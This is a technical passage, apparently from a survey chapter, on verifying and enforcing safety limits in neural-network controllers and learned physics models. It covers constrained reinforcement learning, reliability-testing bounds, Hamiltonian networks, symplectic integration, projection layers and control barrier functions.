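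### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning treats safety as a separate requirement instead of folding it into the reward. The usual formulation is

maximise E[Σ r(xₜ, uₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ d,

where r is the reward, c is a safety cost, d is a budget, and E denotes the average over episodes. Suppose c is 1 whenever the plant is outside its limits and 0 otherwise. A budget of d = 0.1 then permits one violation in every tenth episode, or ten violations in every hundredth. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this insufficient for tasks such as collision avoidance, where one violation can be catastrophic.

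The probability of at least one violation in an episode can't exceed the expected number of violations, so with a budget of d = 0.01, at least 99% of episodes are free of them. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this and rely on it in their experiments. They also tried to constrain the probability directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because a signal that only records whether an episode was safe carries little information.

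*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses constraints under which a low cost at one step can't offset an excess at another. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state and reshapes the objective so that the optimal controller stays within budget with probability one. These formulations set a stricter goal for training, but the algorithm still has to estimate from sampled episodes whether it has met that goal.

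Changing the formulation also doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and performance. In *CAPSULE* (2026), a Lagrange-multiplier method had the most violations of any method tested on a simulated hopping robot, and it earned more reward because it ignored the safety constraints. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that several methods set to allow zero violations often learned the task poorly.

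Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm keeps the expected cost within budget, with high probability, throughout learning. They assume that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by no more than a known bound, and that at least one controller is safe for every plant within that bound. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because no controller could be certified as safe if the plant could behave in any way.

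### Equalities

An inequality leaves room for error. If the limit is 1 and we train the network to stay below 0.9, errors of up to 0.1 don't break the limit. But a conservation law, such as Jω + h = H for the satellite with one reaction wheel, is an equality, so any error violates it. Zhao and colleagues note that an equality can be written as two opposite inequalities, but if we tighten both by a margin, no state satisfies the pair. A network fitted to data practically never has an error of exactly zero, so it will almost always violate the law slightly.

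For conservation laws, this problem affects learned dynamics models, not controllers. A model's errors can also compound, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model adds 0.1% to the satellite's angular momentum at every step, the total after 1,000 steps is about 2.7 times the correct value. Exact conservation has to come from the model's structure.

### What "probability" refers to

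A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. InnoCube's network, for example, always produces the same three outputs from the same 39 inputs. So a claim that it has a 0.1% chance of breaking a limit can't be about the network alone.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, addressed the same puzzle for ordinary programs. A program is either correct or incorrect, but it receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from its environment, so its errors appear at random. Similarly, the probability of a violation measures how often the environment produces a state that the network handles badly. It therefore depends on both the network and its environment.

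Probability can also express ignorance, such as not knowing whether the network has any bad states. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that safety claims should state this kind of uncertainty as a degree of confidence. For example, an engineer might be 95% confident that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 hours. Further testing could raise or lower that confidence even though the controller stays the same.

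Penalty-trained controllers can do well when conditions stay the same. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports three ways of weighting or enforcing constraints for a simulated quadruped, each with fewer than three violations in over 25,000 training steps. That rate is low, but a robot running at 50 commands per second, as Mestres and colleagues' humanoid did, takes 25,000 steps in just over eight minutes.

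Such results may not hold when the plant changes. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained learning algorithms on simulated diabetes treatment, where the plant is a patient whose response to insulin the controller can't observe directly. Controllers that met the safety requirements on the training patients frequently violated them on new ones. This happened across types of diabetes, age groups and algorithms. A robot with an unfamiliar payload poses the same sort of problem.

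The usual defence is to vary the plant randomly during training, as InnoCube's developers did with the satellite's inertia. This covers typical variations better than rare, damaging combinations. In *Keep on Going* (2025), humanoid controllers trained with random disturbances still failed when a second network learned which disturbances to apply, even though the disturbances stayed within the same size limits. *Admissable* (2026) found that controllers trained with randomly missing sensor readings handled the worst-case pattern of missing readings less well than controllers trained against an adversary. On a simulated four-legged robot, the randomly trained controllers performed catastrophically.

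Bad states can also occur without an attacker. Cyranka and colleagues tested a network that swings a pole upright on a moving cart, and halved the simulator's time step. The average score over 100 random starts held up well, but a deliberate search found starting states from which the cart kept gaining speed. Short formulas fitted to imitate the networks were generally less robust than the networks, which suggests that the problem comes from fitting a controller to samples rather than from using a network.

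Developers can train on the failures they find. Training against an adversary made the humanoid controllers in *Keep on Going* more robust, and *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) improved walking controllers by training them on terrains chosen to make them fail. But an adversary is also an optimiser working from samples, so if it finds no more failures, there may be none left or it may have missed some.

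### How rare can testing show violations to be?

If violations occur independently at a constant rate of p per hour, a finished controller has probability e^(−pn) of running for n hours without one. This probability is about 5% when pn = 3 and lower at higher rates, so after n hours without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n. After 300 such hours, for example, the bound is about one violation per 100 hours.

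The usually quoted requirement for the most critical aircraft systems is less than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a whole ten-hour mission. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

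Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours comes out as

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 1% chance of a failure within the next ten hours. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe in that figure before the test begins.

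Strictly, the count of failure-free hours should restart from zero after each repair. Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing one fault in a program may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. The concern is greater with a network, because retraining to remove one violation may change every weight.

Neither 1993 paper was about neural networks. Both concerned conventional software, and the same arithmetic applies to the code of a classical controller.

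Simulation can supply the missing hours. Running 10,000 simulations at a hundred times real speed gives 3 × 10⁹ hours in about 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made far more testing feasible, but added that doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each run can be trusted. A bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in a simulator is also of little use if the simulator gets the friction wrong once in every million hours.

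Having three separately trained networks vote may prevent few failures, because the networks can fail on the same inputs. If each fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, a system running once a second fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Butler and Finelli analyzed this case for three separately written programs and showed that without independence the figure could be anywhere up to about 10⁻². They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same data share its gaps, so there is little reason to expect their failures to be more independent. In Singh's audit, the spread between one model's five outputs was meant to measure uncertainty. It covered the true outcome 4.6% of the time, whereas a well-calibrated spread would have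 covered it 68% of the time.

### Getting more from fewer tests

Rare-event simulation makes failures happen more often, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose a controller fails when a gust w exceeds 6, and w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of failure is about 10⁻⁹, so ordinary sampling needs about a billion gusts to produce one failure. If we draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 6, about half of them cause a failure. Weighting each failure by how much less likely that gust is under the true distribution gives an unbiased estimate, and 10,000 samples put it within about 3% of the true probability.

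The saving depends on knowing the true distribution far out in its tail, where there is hardly any data. If the standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the failure probability is about 290 times higher. The saving also depends on knowing where the failures are. If the controller has a second weak spot, an interval 0.01 wide around w = −4, a gust lands there with a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, over a thousand times the original estimate. Samples centred on 6 would almost never land there. The three-unit network above could contain a bump of this kind.

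Methods that search for failures are still very useful for debugging. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), a search limited to 30 tests of a quadruped found more varied failures than random sampling did. Such a search shows which failures exist, but estimating a failure rate from its results requires the kind of reweighting just described, with the same assumptions.

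Conformal prediction assumes no particular distribution. Suppose a satellite's operators run 99 test episodes and record the highest turning rate in each. If the next episode is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 episodes is equally likely, the chance that its highest rate exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 100. This holds for any network and any plant. But a bound of 10⁻⁹ needs about a billion episodes, and a new payload or a worn bearing breaks the exchangeability.

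Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For a finished network tested on fresh episodes, the 3/n rule is such a bound with δ = 0.05, so about 3,000 episodes without a violation give ε = 0.001.

The training episodes can't be counted the same way, because training selected this network for doing well on them. The simplest correction makes the bound hold for every network that training could have selected. InnoCube's network has about 11,000 weights, and if each is a 32-bit number, the correction raises the requirement from 3,000 clean episodes to nearly 250 million. More refined bounds can require far fewer episodes, but running fresh tests is usually easier.

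Mestres and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their training method. With enough simulated episodes at each update, the constraint holds to within a known margin, with high probability, at every stage of training. The number of episodes required grows with the number of weights. For InnoCube's network, their formula gives about four billion episodes per update, if we set the bounded quantities to 1, the tolerance to 0.01 and the chance of error per update to 0.1%. They acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this condition. It is encouraging that the controllers were much safer in practice than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

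All of these methods still require test conditions that represent the conditions of use, and none reaches 10⁻⁹ without either an enormous number of trials or strong assumptions about where failures lie. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that confidence at that level has to rest largely on belief established before testing starts, and that such belief needs a scientific foundation. A stability proof can be part of that foundation for a classical controller, but for a neural network the foundation would have to come from how the network is built, from a proof about its trained weights, or from something outside the network that limits what it can do.

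## Can a neural network be made to conserve momentum and energy?

A learned dynamics model can predict positions accurately and still get energy wrong. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates each prediction by removing noise in stages, to predict the motion of a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Its mean squared error was lowest on the pendulum, at 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the energy within a predicted pendulum trajectory varied 36,000 times as much as in the true one. The ratio was 23,000 for the spring and 7,500 for the projectile.

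These ratios make the errors sound worse than they are. A frictionless pendulum's energy is constant, so the energy of the true trajectory varies only through numerical noise, with a standard deviation of 6.3 × 10⁻⁷. The model's standard deviation was 0.023, which is under 0.2% of the roughly 14-unit range of starting energies, though the training trajectories last only one second. The work was also a course project with one training run per condition. The result is interesting because the energy varied even though a correction after each step moved the state towards its starting energy, as estimated by another network.

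Some errors are obvious without measuring energy. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Dynamics Models to Natural Constraints*, trained models of a car on data from a driving simulator. They then ran each model for 20 steps, starting with the car at rest and no throttle or steering. An ordinary network predicted that the car would drift away. So did a network trained with penalties for such errors, for the reasons given in the previous section.

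Their remedy was to limit what the network can output. They divided the possible inputs into small cells and used a textbook car model to find a lower and an upper bound on the next state in each cell. The prediction is then

lower + s·(upper − lower),

where s is a network output squashed to lie between 0 and 1. With this design the predicted car stayed almost still, and the largest violation at rest fell about a thousandfold. The guarantee is that predictions stay close to the textbook model, so it is only as good as that model and the bounds, which Sridhar and colleagues estimated by sampling each cell. Conservation laws allow something stricter, because the network's structure can make the errors cancel exactly.

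### Equal and opposite forces

Suppose a network predicts the forces between two bodies with no external forces on them. It predicts 1.00 N on body 1 and −0.98 N on body 2. The two forces should be equal and opposite, so the remaining 0.02 N wrongly accelerates the pair. After 100 seconds at these values, the pair's total momentum has changed by 2 kg m/s, when it should have stayed constant.

To prevent this, let g(a, b) be the network's raw output for the force on body a from body b, and use

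F(a, b) = ½[g(a, b) − g(b, a)].

Swapping a and b flips the sign, so F(b, a) = −F(a, b) whatever the weights are. In the example the forces become 0.99 N and −0.99 N, and the total momentum stays constant. With more bodies, the forces cancel pair by pair. But 0.99 N may still be the wrong force. If the true force is 1.20 N, both bodies will accelerate too slowly.

Prantl and colleagues built this antisymmetry into a particle-based fluid simulator in 2022. They changed only the network's last layer, which learns half of its filter and fills the other half with the negated mirror image of the first. Gravity comes from outside the fluid, so they added it separately. The simulator's momentum error was 0.095 without the antisymmetric layer and zero with it.

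The symmetry also changed what the network learned. Prantl and colleagues trained on columns of liquid at rest. A network can fit that data by cancelling gravity at each particle, but this fails when the liquid is in free fall. The antisymmetric network can't do this because its forces must sum to zero. In free fall, its error was about 6, compared with 46.36 for the network without the symmetry and 19.68 for a conventional particle solver. However, a basic version without the symmetry did very well on single-step predictions, so the problem would not have shown up in a short test.

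Equal and opposite forces conserve linear momentum, but not necessarily angular momentum. If two bodies 2 metres apart push each other sideways with 0.1 N in opposite directions, the forces sum to zero but produce a torque of 0.2 N m, and the pair starts spinning by itself. To prevent this, the forces must also act along the line between the bodies. One way to ensure this is to have the network predict a potential energy that depends only on the distances between bodies, and take the forces from its slope. *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations* (2026) proves that linear and angular momentum are then both constant.

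For the satellite with one reaction wheel, an even simpler method is to have the model predict only the wheel's momentum h and compute the body's turning rate from ω = (H − h)/J. The model then can't create angular momentum the way the one in the earlier example did. J must be accurate, because a wrong inertia gives a wrong turning rate even though the computed total, Jω + h, stays constant.

### Energy from one learned function

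To conserve energy, a network can predict a single number and derive the motion from it. In Hamiltonian mechanics the state consists of positions q and momenta p. A function H(q, p), which is the total energy for ordinary mechanical systems, determines how they change:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

A Hamiltonian neural network uses a trained network as H and computes these slopes by automatic differentiation, the same procedure that supplies gradients for training. Training adjusts the weights until the slopes match the rates of change in the data. Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Benchmarking Energy-Conserving Neural Networks for Learning Dynamics from Data*, trace the design to Greydanus and colleagues in 2019 and give the short proof that H stays constant. By the chain rule,

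dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt)
= (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q)
= 0.

The two terms cancel for any H, so even an untrained network with random weights conserves its own H exactly. Training makes H resemble the plant's energy.

Robots usually measure joint angles and velocities, not momenta. Lagrangian networks work with these directly. The Deep Lagrangian Networks of Lutter and Peters use one network for the mass matrix M(q), which describes how strongly the robot resists acceleration in each posture, and another for the potential energy V(q). They construct M so that kinetic energy is always positive. For a single joint with velocity v and motor torque τ, the equation of motion is

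M(dv/dt) + ½M′v² + V′ = τ,

where M′ and V′ are slopes with respect to q. Multiplying by v turns the left side into the rate of change of E = ½Mv² + V, so

dE/dt = τv.

The right side is the power the motor supplies. The model's energy therefore changes only by the work the motor does, and stays constant when the motor is off.

Lutter and Peters used such models to control physical machines in real time and found that the models learned the dynamics better than standard networks did. They also point out that the classical method of fitting a robot's parameters to data can return negative masses, so equations written by an engineer don't guarantee a physically plausible model.

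### Taking steps in time

Both proofs assume that time is continuous, but a computer advances in steps. Take a mass on a spring with H = ½(q² + p²) and a step of 0.1. The simplest rule computes both updates from the old values:

q ← q + 0.1p and p ← p − 0.1q.

Each step multiplies the energy by exactly 1.01. After 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times too large, even though H is exactly right.

We can fix this by updating p first and using the new p to update q, which keeps q² + p² − 0.1qp exactly constant. For a mass released from rest, the true energy then stays within about 5% of its starting value. Rules of this type are called symplectic. They preserve areas in the plane of q and p, and under suitable conditions they keep a slightly modified energy almost constant for a very long time.

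Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, separated the effect of the network's structure from the effect of the stepping rule. They trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one, each with about 8,600 weights, on the same pendulum data and ran both with RK4, which is accurate but not symplectic. Over about 16 swings, the ordinary network's energy error kept growing, while the Hamiltonian network's levelled off within the first swing and ended 42 times smaller. The Hamiltonian network's trajectory error was only slightly smaller than the ordinary network's early on, but 15.8 times smaller at the end.

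The Hamiltonian network took 2.7 times as long per step as the ordinary network, and with only eight training trajectories the ordinary network was twice as accurate. When Kemunto and colleagues switched one trained Hamiltonian network to a standard symplectic rule, its energy error became 2.7 times larger. That rule assumes that H is a function of p plus a function of q, which a general-purpose network doesn't satisfy. To benefit from a symplectic rule, designers have to build this split into the network or choose a rule that doesn't need it.

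Prediction errors do more damage in harder systems. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* reports a test on three bodies attracting each other by gravity. The researchers trained several models to predict single steps, ran each for 2,000 steps from 192 starting states, and measured the error in the true energy as a multiple of its starting value.

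| Model | Typical error after 100 steps | Typical error after 2,000 steps | Runs that became non-finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.6 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Energy penalty, weight 1 | 3.3 | over 10,000 | 123 |
| Energy penalty, weight 100 | 0.011 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Network predicting rates of change (neural ODE) | 0.08 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Symplectic network | 0.40 | 7.1 | 0 |

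The symplectic network was the only one whose error stayed below 10,000 in every run, but an error of 7.1 means that the predicted energy was off by 710%. After 100 steps, the neural ODE was five times more accurate than the symplectic network, and the heavily penalised network was 36 times more accurate. An MPC scheme that replans constantly might only need to predict 100 steps ahead, so a model without the guarantee could be the better choice there.

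Rounding adds a little more error, so "exact" conservation in software always means exact up to rounding. A 32-bit addition can be off by about six parts in a hundred million. Over a million steps, that could add up to 6% at worst, though random errors would largely cancel.

### Which energy does the model conserve?

A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned energy, which can differ from the plant's true energy. If the learned energy is within e of the true energy (after subtracting a constant) and the model holds it fixed, the true energy can change by at most 2e along the predicted path. Kemunto and colleagues found a maximum difference of 0.0002 in the region they checked, so the bound there is 0.0004. They measured a drift of about 0.0002.

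The gap can be much larger when the data don't determine the energy. A 1 kg mass on a spring of stiffness 4 N/m moves exactly like a 2 kg mass on a spring of stiffness 8 N/m, so a network trained only on free motion could learn either system. Its predictions of that motion would be perfect and its energy constant, but the energy could be wrong by a factor of two. The error would matter as soon as a motor pushed on the mass. From rest at the spring's neutral position, a 1 N push accelerates the 1 kg mass at 1 m/s² and the 2 kg mass at 0.5 m/s². *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026) notes that this scaling ambiguity can arise when there are no momentum data. Training data with known motor forces would distinguish the two systems in this example.

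The ambiguity is worse with several coordinates. *Learning momenta for Hamiltonian-based models* (2026) points out that if the data contain only positions and their rates of change, infinitely many pairs of energy and momentum describe the same motion. In its experiment with a rolling disk, the true angular momenta were constant along the test path, but none of the learned momenta were.

Training a network to find any quantity that stays constant doesn't solve this either. When Bukowski and colleagues trained one without any information about energy, its output had almost no linear correlation with the energy of the pendulum or the spring. Adding a weak training signal that tied the output to the true energy at the start of each trajectory raised the squared correlation above 0.99.

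Conserving one quantity also doesn't ensure that others stay constant. Kemunto and colleagues repeated their comparison on a planet-like orbit, where angular momentum should be constant too. After about 1.6 orbits, the Hamiltonian network's angular momentum had drifted by 0.18, roughly a sixth of a typical orbit's total. This drift was about a quarter of the ordinary network's, but nothing in the Hamiltonian network's design forced angular momentum to stay constant. A potential that depends only on distance would have enforced this.

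Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, tries to state in advance how long a model's prediction will stay near the true energy. The number of steps is

T = (mε − ε₀)/δ, rounded down.

Here ε is the allowed distance from the correct energy level and m is the smallest slope of the energy near that level, so mε is the largest energy error allowed. The error starts at ε₀ and grows by at most δ per step. If mε is 0.10 and both ε₀ and δ are 0.01, the prediction is guaranteed to stay within ε of the correct level for nine steps.

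In Wang's test on an orbit problem, where the model received positions and momenta directly, a symplectic network achieved a horizon of only one to six steps, depending on the tolerance, in all five training runs. An ordinary network did not reach one step in any run. Wang also estimates δ from calibration data, so the guarantee has the same weakness between samples as the tests in the previous section.

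When the models had to learn their own coordinates from observations, the symplectic network lost its advantage. A symplectic rule in learned coordinates conserves some quantity, but not necessarily the plant's energy. A less rigid approach, which trained a separate output to stay constant and then matched it to the true energy, did better. Its horizons were about 1.3 times as long as the ordinary network's on a pendulum and 2.3 times as long on a more nonlinear oscillator. A robot that works from camera images has to learn its coordinates, so built-in symplectic structure may help it less than tests on clean states suggest.

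### Projecting predictions back

Another option is to let the network predict freely and then correct the result. Let C(z) be the conserved quantity and C₀ its starting value. The correction moves the state z along the gradient of C:

z ← z − (C(z) − C₀)∇C(z)/|∇C(z)|².

Suppose C is the spring energy ½(q² + p²), C₀ is 0.5, and the network predicts q = 0.9 and p = 0.6. The predicted energy is 0.585. One correction gives q ≈ 0.835 and p ≈ 0.556, with an energy of about 0.503, and a second brings the energy to within about 0.000005 of C₀. Momentum is a linear function of the velocities, so one correction is exact. Bukowski and colleagues' guidance applied one such correction per step using a learned energy, so it didn't enforce conservation of the true energy.

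Projection doesn't ensure that the predicted state is correct, even though its energy is. Every point on the circle q² + p² = 1 has the same energy, so a prediction can be half a swing late and still satisfy the constraint. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* tested projection in DreamerV3, a network that learns a compressed state from video and predicts how that state will change. Projecting each predicted state back towards the starting value of a learned energy-like quantity reduced the 50-step error by only 2.9% to 3.5% in three trained models. Random constraints of the same form usually made predictions much worse, with a median increase in error of 54%, so the learned quantity was probably meaningful. In one of the three models, however, 3 of 20 random constraints reduced the error more than the learned quantity did. The experiment had no motor commands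 or contacts.

Spotorno and colleagues build the known physical equations into the time-stepping rule, so the network only has to learn what those equations leave out, such as wear or friction. For systems with known invariants, a version of their architecture also projects every prediction back onto those invariants while the model is in use. This projection requires smooth, independent constraints and extra computation at each step. Unlike a Hamiltonian network, the method can enforce whichever constraints hold, even if the machine doesn't conserve energy.

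### Friction, contact and motors

Most machines don't conserve mechanical energy. A ball that hits the floor at 4 m/s and rebounds at 2 m/s has lost three quarters of its kinetic energy. The satellite starts at rest, and its battery supplies the energy to turn it, so a model that held mechanical energy constant would predict that the satellite could never start turning. The model can still conserve angular momentum, because the motor's torque and any friction in the bearing are internal to the satellite.

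Models called port-Hamiltonian therefore keep an account of energy instead of holding it constant. They have the form

dx/dt = (A − R)∇H + Bu,

where x is the state and u the command. The matrix A is antisymmetric, which makes its contribution to dH/dt cancel as before. R represents friction, and its construction ensures that it can only remove energy. This gives

dH/dt = −∇Hᵀ R ∇H + ∇Hᵀ B u.

The first term is never positive, so energy can enter the model only through the command. *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* uses separate networks for the mass matrix, the potential energy, the friction and the effect of the command.

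Guaranteeing that friction never adds energy doesn't guarantee that it removes energy at the right rate. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, a port-Hamiltonian model of bodies with drag lost energy at roughly half the true rate. Other ways of adding friction can even add energy. According to *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026), simply shrinking some of the coordinates at each step can raise the learned energy if that energy isn't quadratic.

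Energy should also change when a controller does work, so a flat energy curve would be wrong in that case. In *HaM-World* (2026), a world model for planning, the learned energy drifts only at the percent level without commands, and commands that do more work move the state across more energy levels.

*Physically Native World Models* (2026) argues that a model for robotics should start from Hamiltonian dynamics and add terms for friction, commands and leftover effects such as impacts. If the leftover term is an unrestricted network, it can create energy or momentum, so conservation is no longer guaranteed. It may also account for more of the motion than intended. In the three-body work, an unrestricted network added alongside a structured force law supplied about 42% of the force. Penalising the network reduced its share to 0.01%.

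### From a conserving model to a controller

Structure in a learned model can help to prove a controller stable. Suppose a robot arm has true potential energy V(q) and a network has learned an estimate V̂(q). With q measured from the target posture and v the joint velocities, the controller cancels the estimated gravity and adds a spring and damping:

u = ∇V̂(q) − kq − dv.

The function W = ½vᵀMv + V(q) − V̂(q) + ½k|q|² then satisfies dW/dt = −d|v|² however wrong V̂ is, by the same cancellation as in the satellite's proof. If k is large enough to outweigh the error, the arm settles near the target. For example, with k = 10 N m per radian, a constant error of 0.5 N m in the gravity torque leaves the arm about 3° off.

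An ordinary network that predicts the gravity torques directly doesn't have this protection. Suppose its errors on two joints are −0.1q₂ and 0.1q₁. If the joints move around a circle of radius 1 radian in the direction of those errors, they gain about 0.63 joules on every lap. Unless the damping removes that much, the oscillation grows. Like the proofs for classical controllers, the proof for the structured version assumes prompt measurements and motors that don't saturate. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) describes an energy-based tracking controller that uses a Hamiltonian network on a real wheeled robot.

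A model's errors matter more in planning, because a planner searches for the commands with the best predicted outcome and so tends to select those whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one unit. The plan that looks best will on average look about 3.2 units better than it is. If a model wrongly predicts a small gain in angular momentum whenever a satellite swings its arm to the left, an optimiser may well plan to turn the satellite with that movement. Bhundiya and colleagues' arm manoeuvres do turn the satellite, but only because the momentum equation constrained the optimiser.

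A conserving model closes this loophole but can leave others, such as wrong masses, missing contacts or underestimated friction. It may also fail to account for a change in the plant. In the three-body study, a symplectic network trained on attracting bodies kept predicting attraction after the experimenters reversed the sign of gravity. A version designed to make force proportional to the strength of gravity predicted the reversal correctly.

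A controller can be unsafe even if its model is perfectly accurate. The satellite model that computes ω from h conserves angular momentum exactly, but a plan made with it can still overload the wheel. The controller needs separate limits on wheel speed, contact force and distance to obstacles.

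## Can a network's commands be forced to stay within limits?

A fixed limit on a single command is easy to enforce. If a motor can deliver at most u_max and z is the network's raw output, the controller can send

u = u_max · tanh(z),

where tanh is a smooth function whose values always lie between −1 and 1. The limit then holds for any weights and any input, which is enough to refute the blanket claim that networks can't guarantee constraints. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, list several standard network components that enforce simple limits like this one.

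Clipping z to the same range gives the same guarantee but makes training harder. Once z is past the limit, small changes in z don't affect the command, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't bring z back. The slope of tanh gets small as z moves away from zero (about 0.01 at z = 3) but never reaches zero.

Neither method can handle a limit that links several commands. Suppose a spacecraft has two thrusters on one power supply, so their commands must satisfy u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and the network outputs (0.9, 0.5). Each command is within its own limit, but their sum is 1.4, which exceeds the shared limit of 1.

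### Projection

A projection layer replaces the network's output with the closest allowed command. For one linear limit, there is a simple formula. Write the limit as aᵀu ≤ b and the network's output as y. If y satisfies the limit, the layer leaves it alone. If not, the closest allowed point lies on the boundary aᵀu = b, and the shortest path there runs at right angles to the boundary, in the direction of −a. So u = y − ta for some t, and substituting this into aᵀu = b gives t = (aᵀy − b)/|a|². A single formula covers both cases:

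u = y − a · max(0, aᵀy − b)/|a|².

For the thrusters, a = (1, 1) and b = 1. The excess is 0.4 and |a|² is 2, so the layer subtracts 0.2 from each command and sends (0.7, 0.3).

Many networks already use the function max(0, ·) between layers, so the formula can serve as the network's last layer, and gradients pass through it during training. Both a and b can also depend on the state, so the formula can enforce limits on what the plant does.

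### From the state to the command

A controller doesn't choose the plant's turning rate or its distance to an obstacle directly. A control barrier function converts a limit on such a quantity into a limit on the command. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller may only send commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may only fall slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h is never less than h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative, so a plant that starts inside the safe region stays there. In most models of vehicles and robots, the command enters the equations of motion linearly. The condition is then a linear limit on the command, and the projection formula applies.

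Suppose the one-axis satellite must not turn faster than 0.05 rad/s. Its inertia J is still 10 kg m², but it now has a stronger motor that can deliver 0.1 N m. With h = 0.05 − ω, the equation J dω/dt = u gives dh/dt = −u/10. For α = 0.5 the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(0.05 − ω).

When the satellite rotates at 0.04 rad/s, the torque may be at most 0.05 N m, so if the network outputs 0.08 N m, the layer reduces it to 0.05 N m. At 0.05 rad/s, the layer blocks any torque that would speed the satellite up. The same condition, with the signs reversed, applies to rotation in the other direction.

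*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes high values of α as less restrictive but more short-sighted. With α = 5, the layer would not change the network's 0.08 N m command until the satellite reached 0.0484 rad/s.

### Wrong models, wrong measurements and slow sampling

The proof assumes that the equation for dω/dt is right. Suppose an outside torque of 0.01 N m, which the model omits, pushes the satellite the way it is already turning, and the network keeps asking for 0.08. While the layer is active, the true motion follows

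10 dω/dt = 5(0.05 − ω) + 0.01.

The rate settles at 0.052 rad/s, where the right side is zero. The satellite stays over the limit indefinitely, even though every command satisfies the layer's condition.

If we know the unmodelled torque never exceeds 0.01 N m, we can subtract that amount and require u ≤ 5(0.05 − ω) − 0.01. The limit then holds again, but at 0.04 rad/s the network may use only 0.04 N m. An error in the inertia J does no harm in this example if the controller updates fast enough, because the permitted torque at the limit is zero whatever J is. But if the gyroscope reads 0.005 rad/s too low, the true rate can reach 0.055 rad/s.

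The condition also has to hold at every instant, but a computer keeps each command fixed until the next sample. Suppose the controller runs once a second with α = 5. At 0.045 rad/s, the condition permits 0.25 N m, so the motor can deliver its full 0.1 N m. One second later, the satellite is turning at 0.055 rad/s, which is above the limit. With α = 0.5, the layer would have permitted only 0.025 N m, and the rate would have reached 0.0475 rad/s. With fast enough sampling, though, the higher α would reduce the excess from the unmodelled torque from 0.002 to 0.0002 rad/s.

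*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can tighten the condition to keep the plant safe between samples. The tightening depends on how fast the plant can change, so it too requires a model.

### When no command is allowed

A projection layer needs at least one allowed command to project onto, and whether one exists depends on the choice of h. For the earlier car, which can brake at 6 m/s², if h is simply the distance d to the obstacle, the condition doesn't restrict the acceleration, because d changes at the rate −v whatever the driver does at that instant.

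A better choice subtracts the stopping distance: h = d − v²/12. With acceleration a, the condition becomes

a ≤ 6(αh/v − 1).

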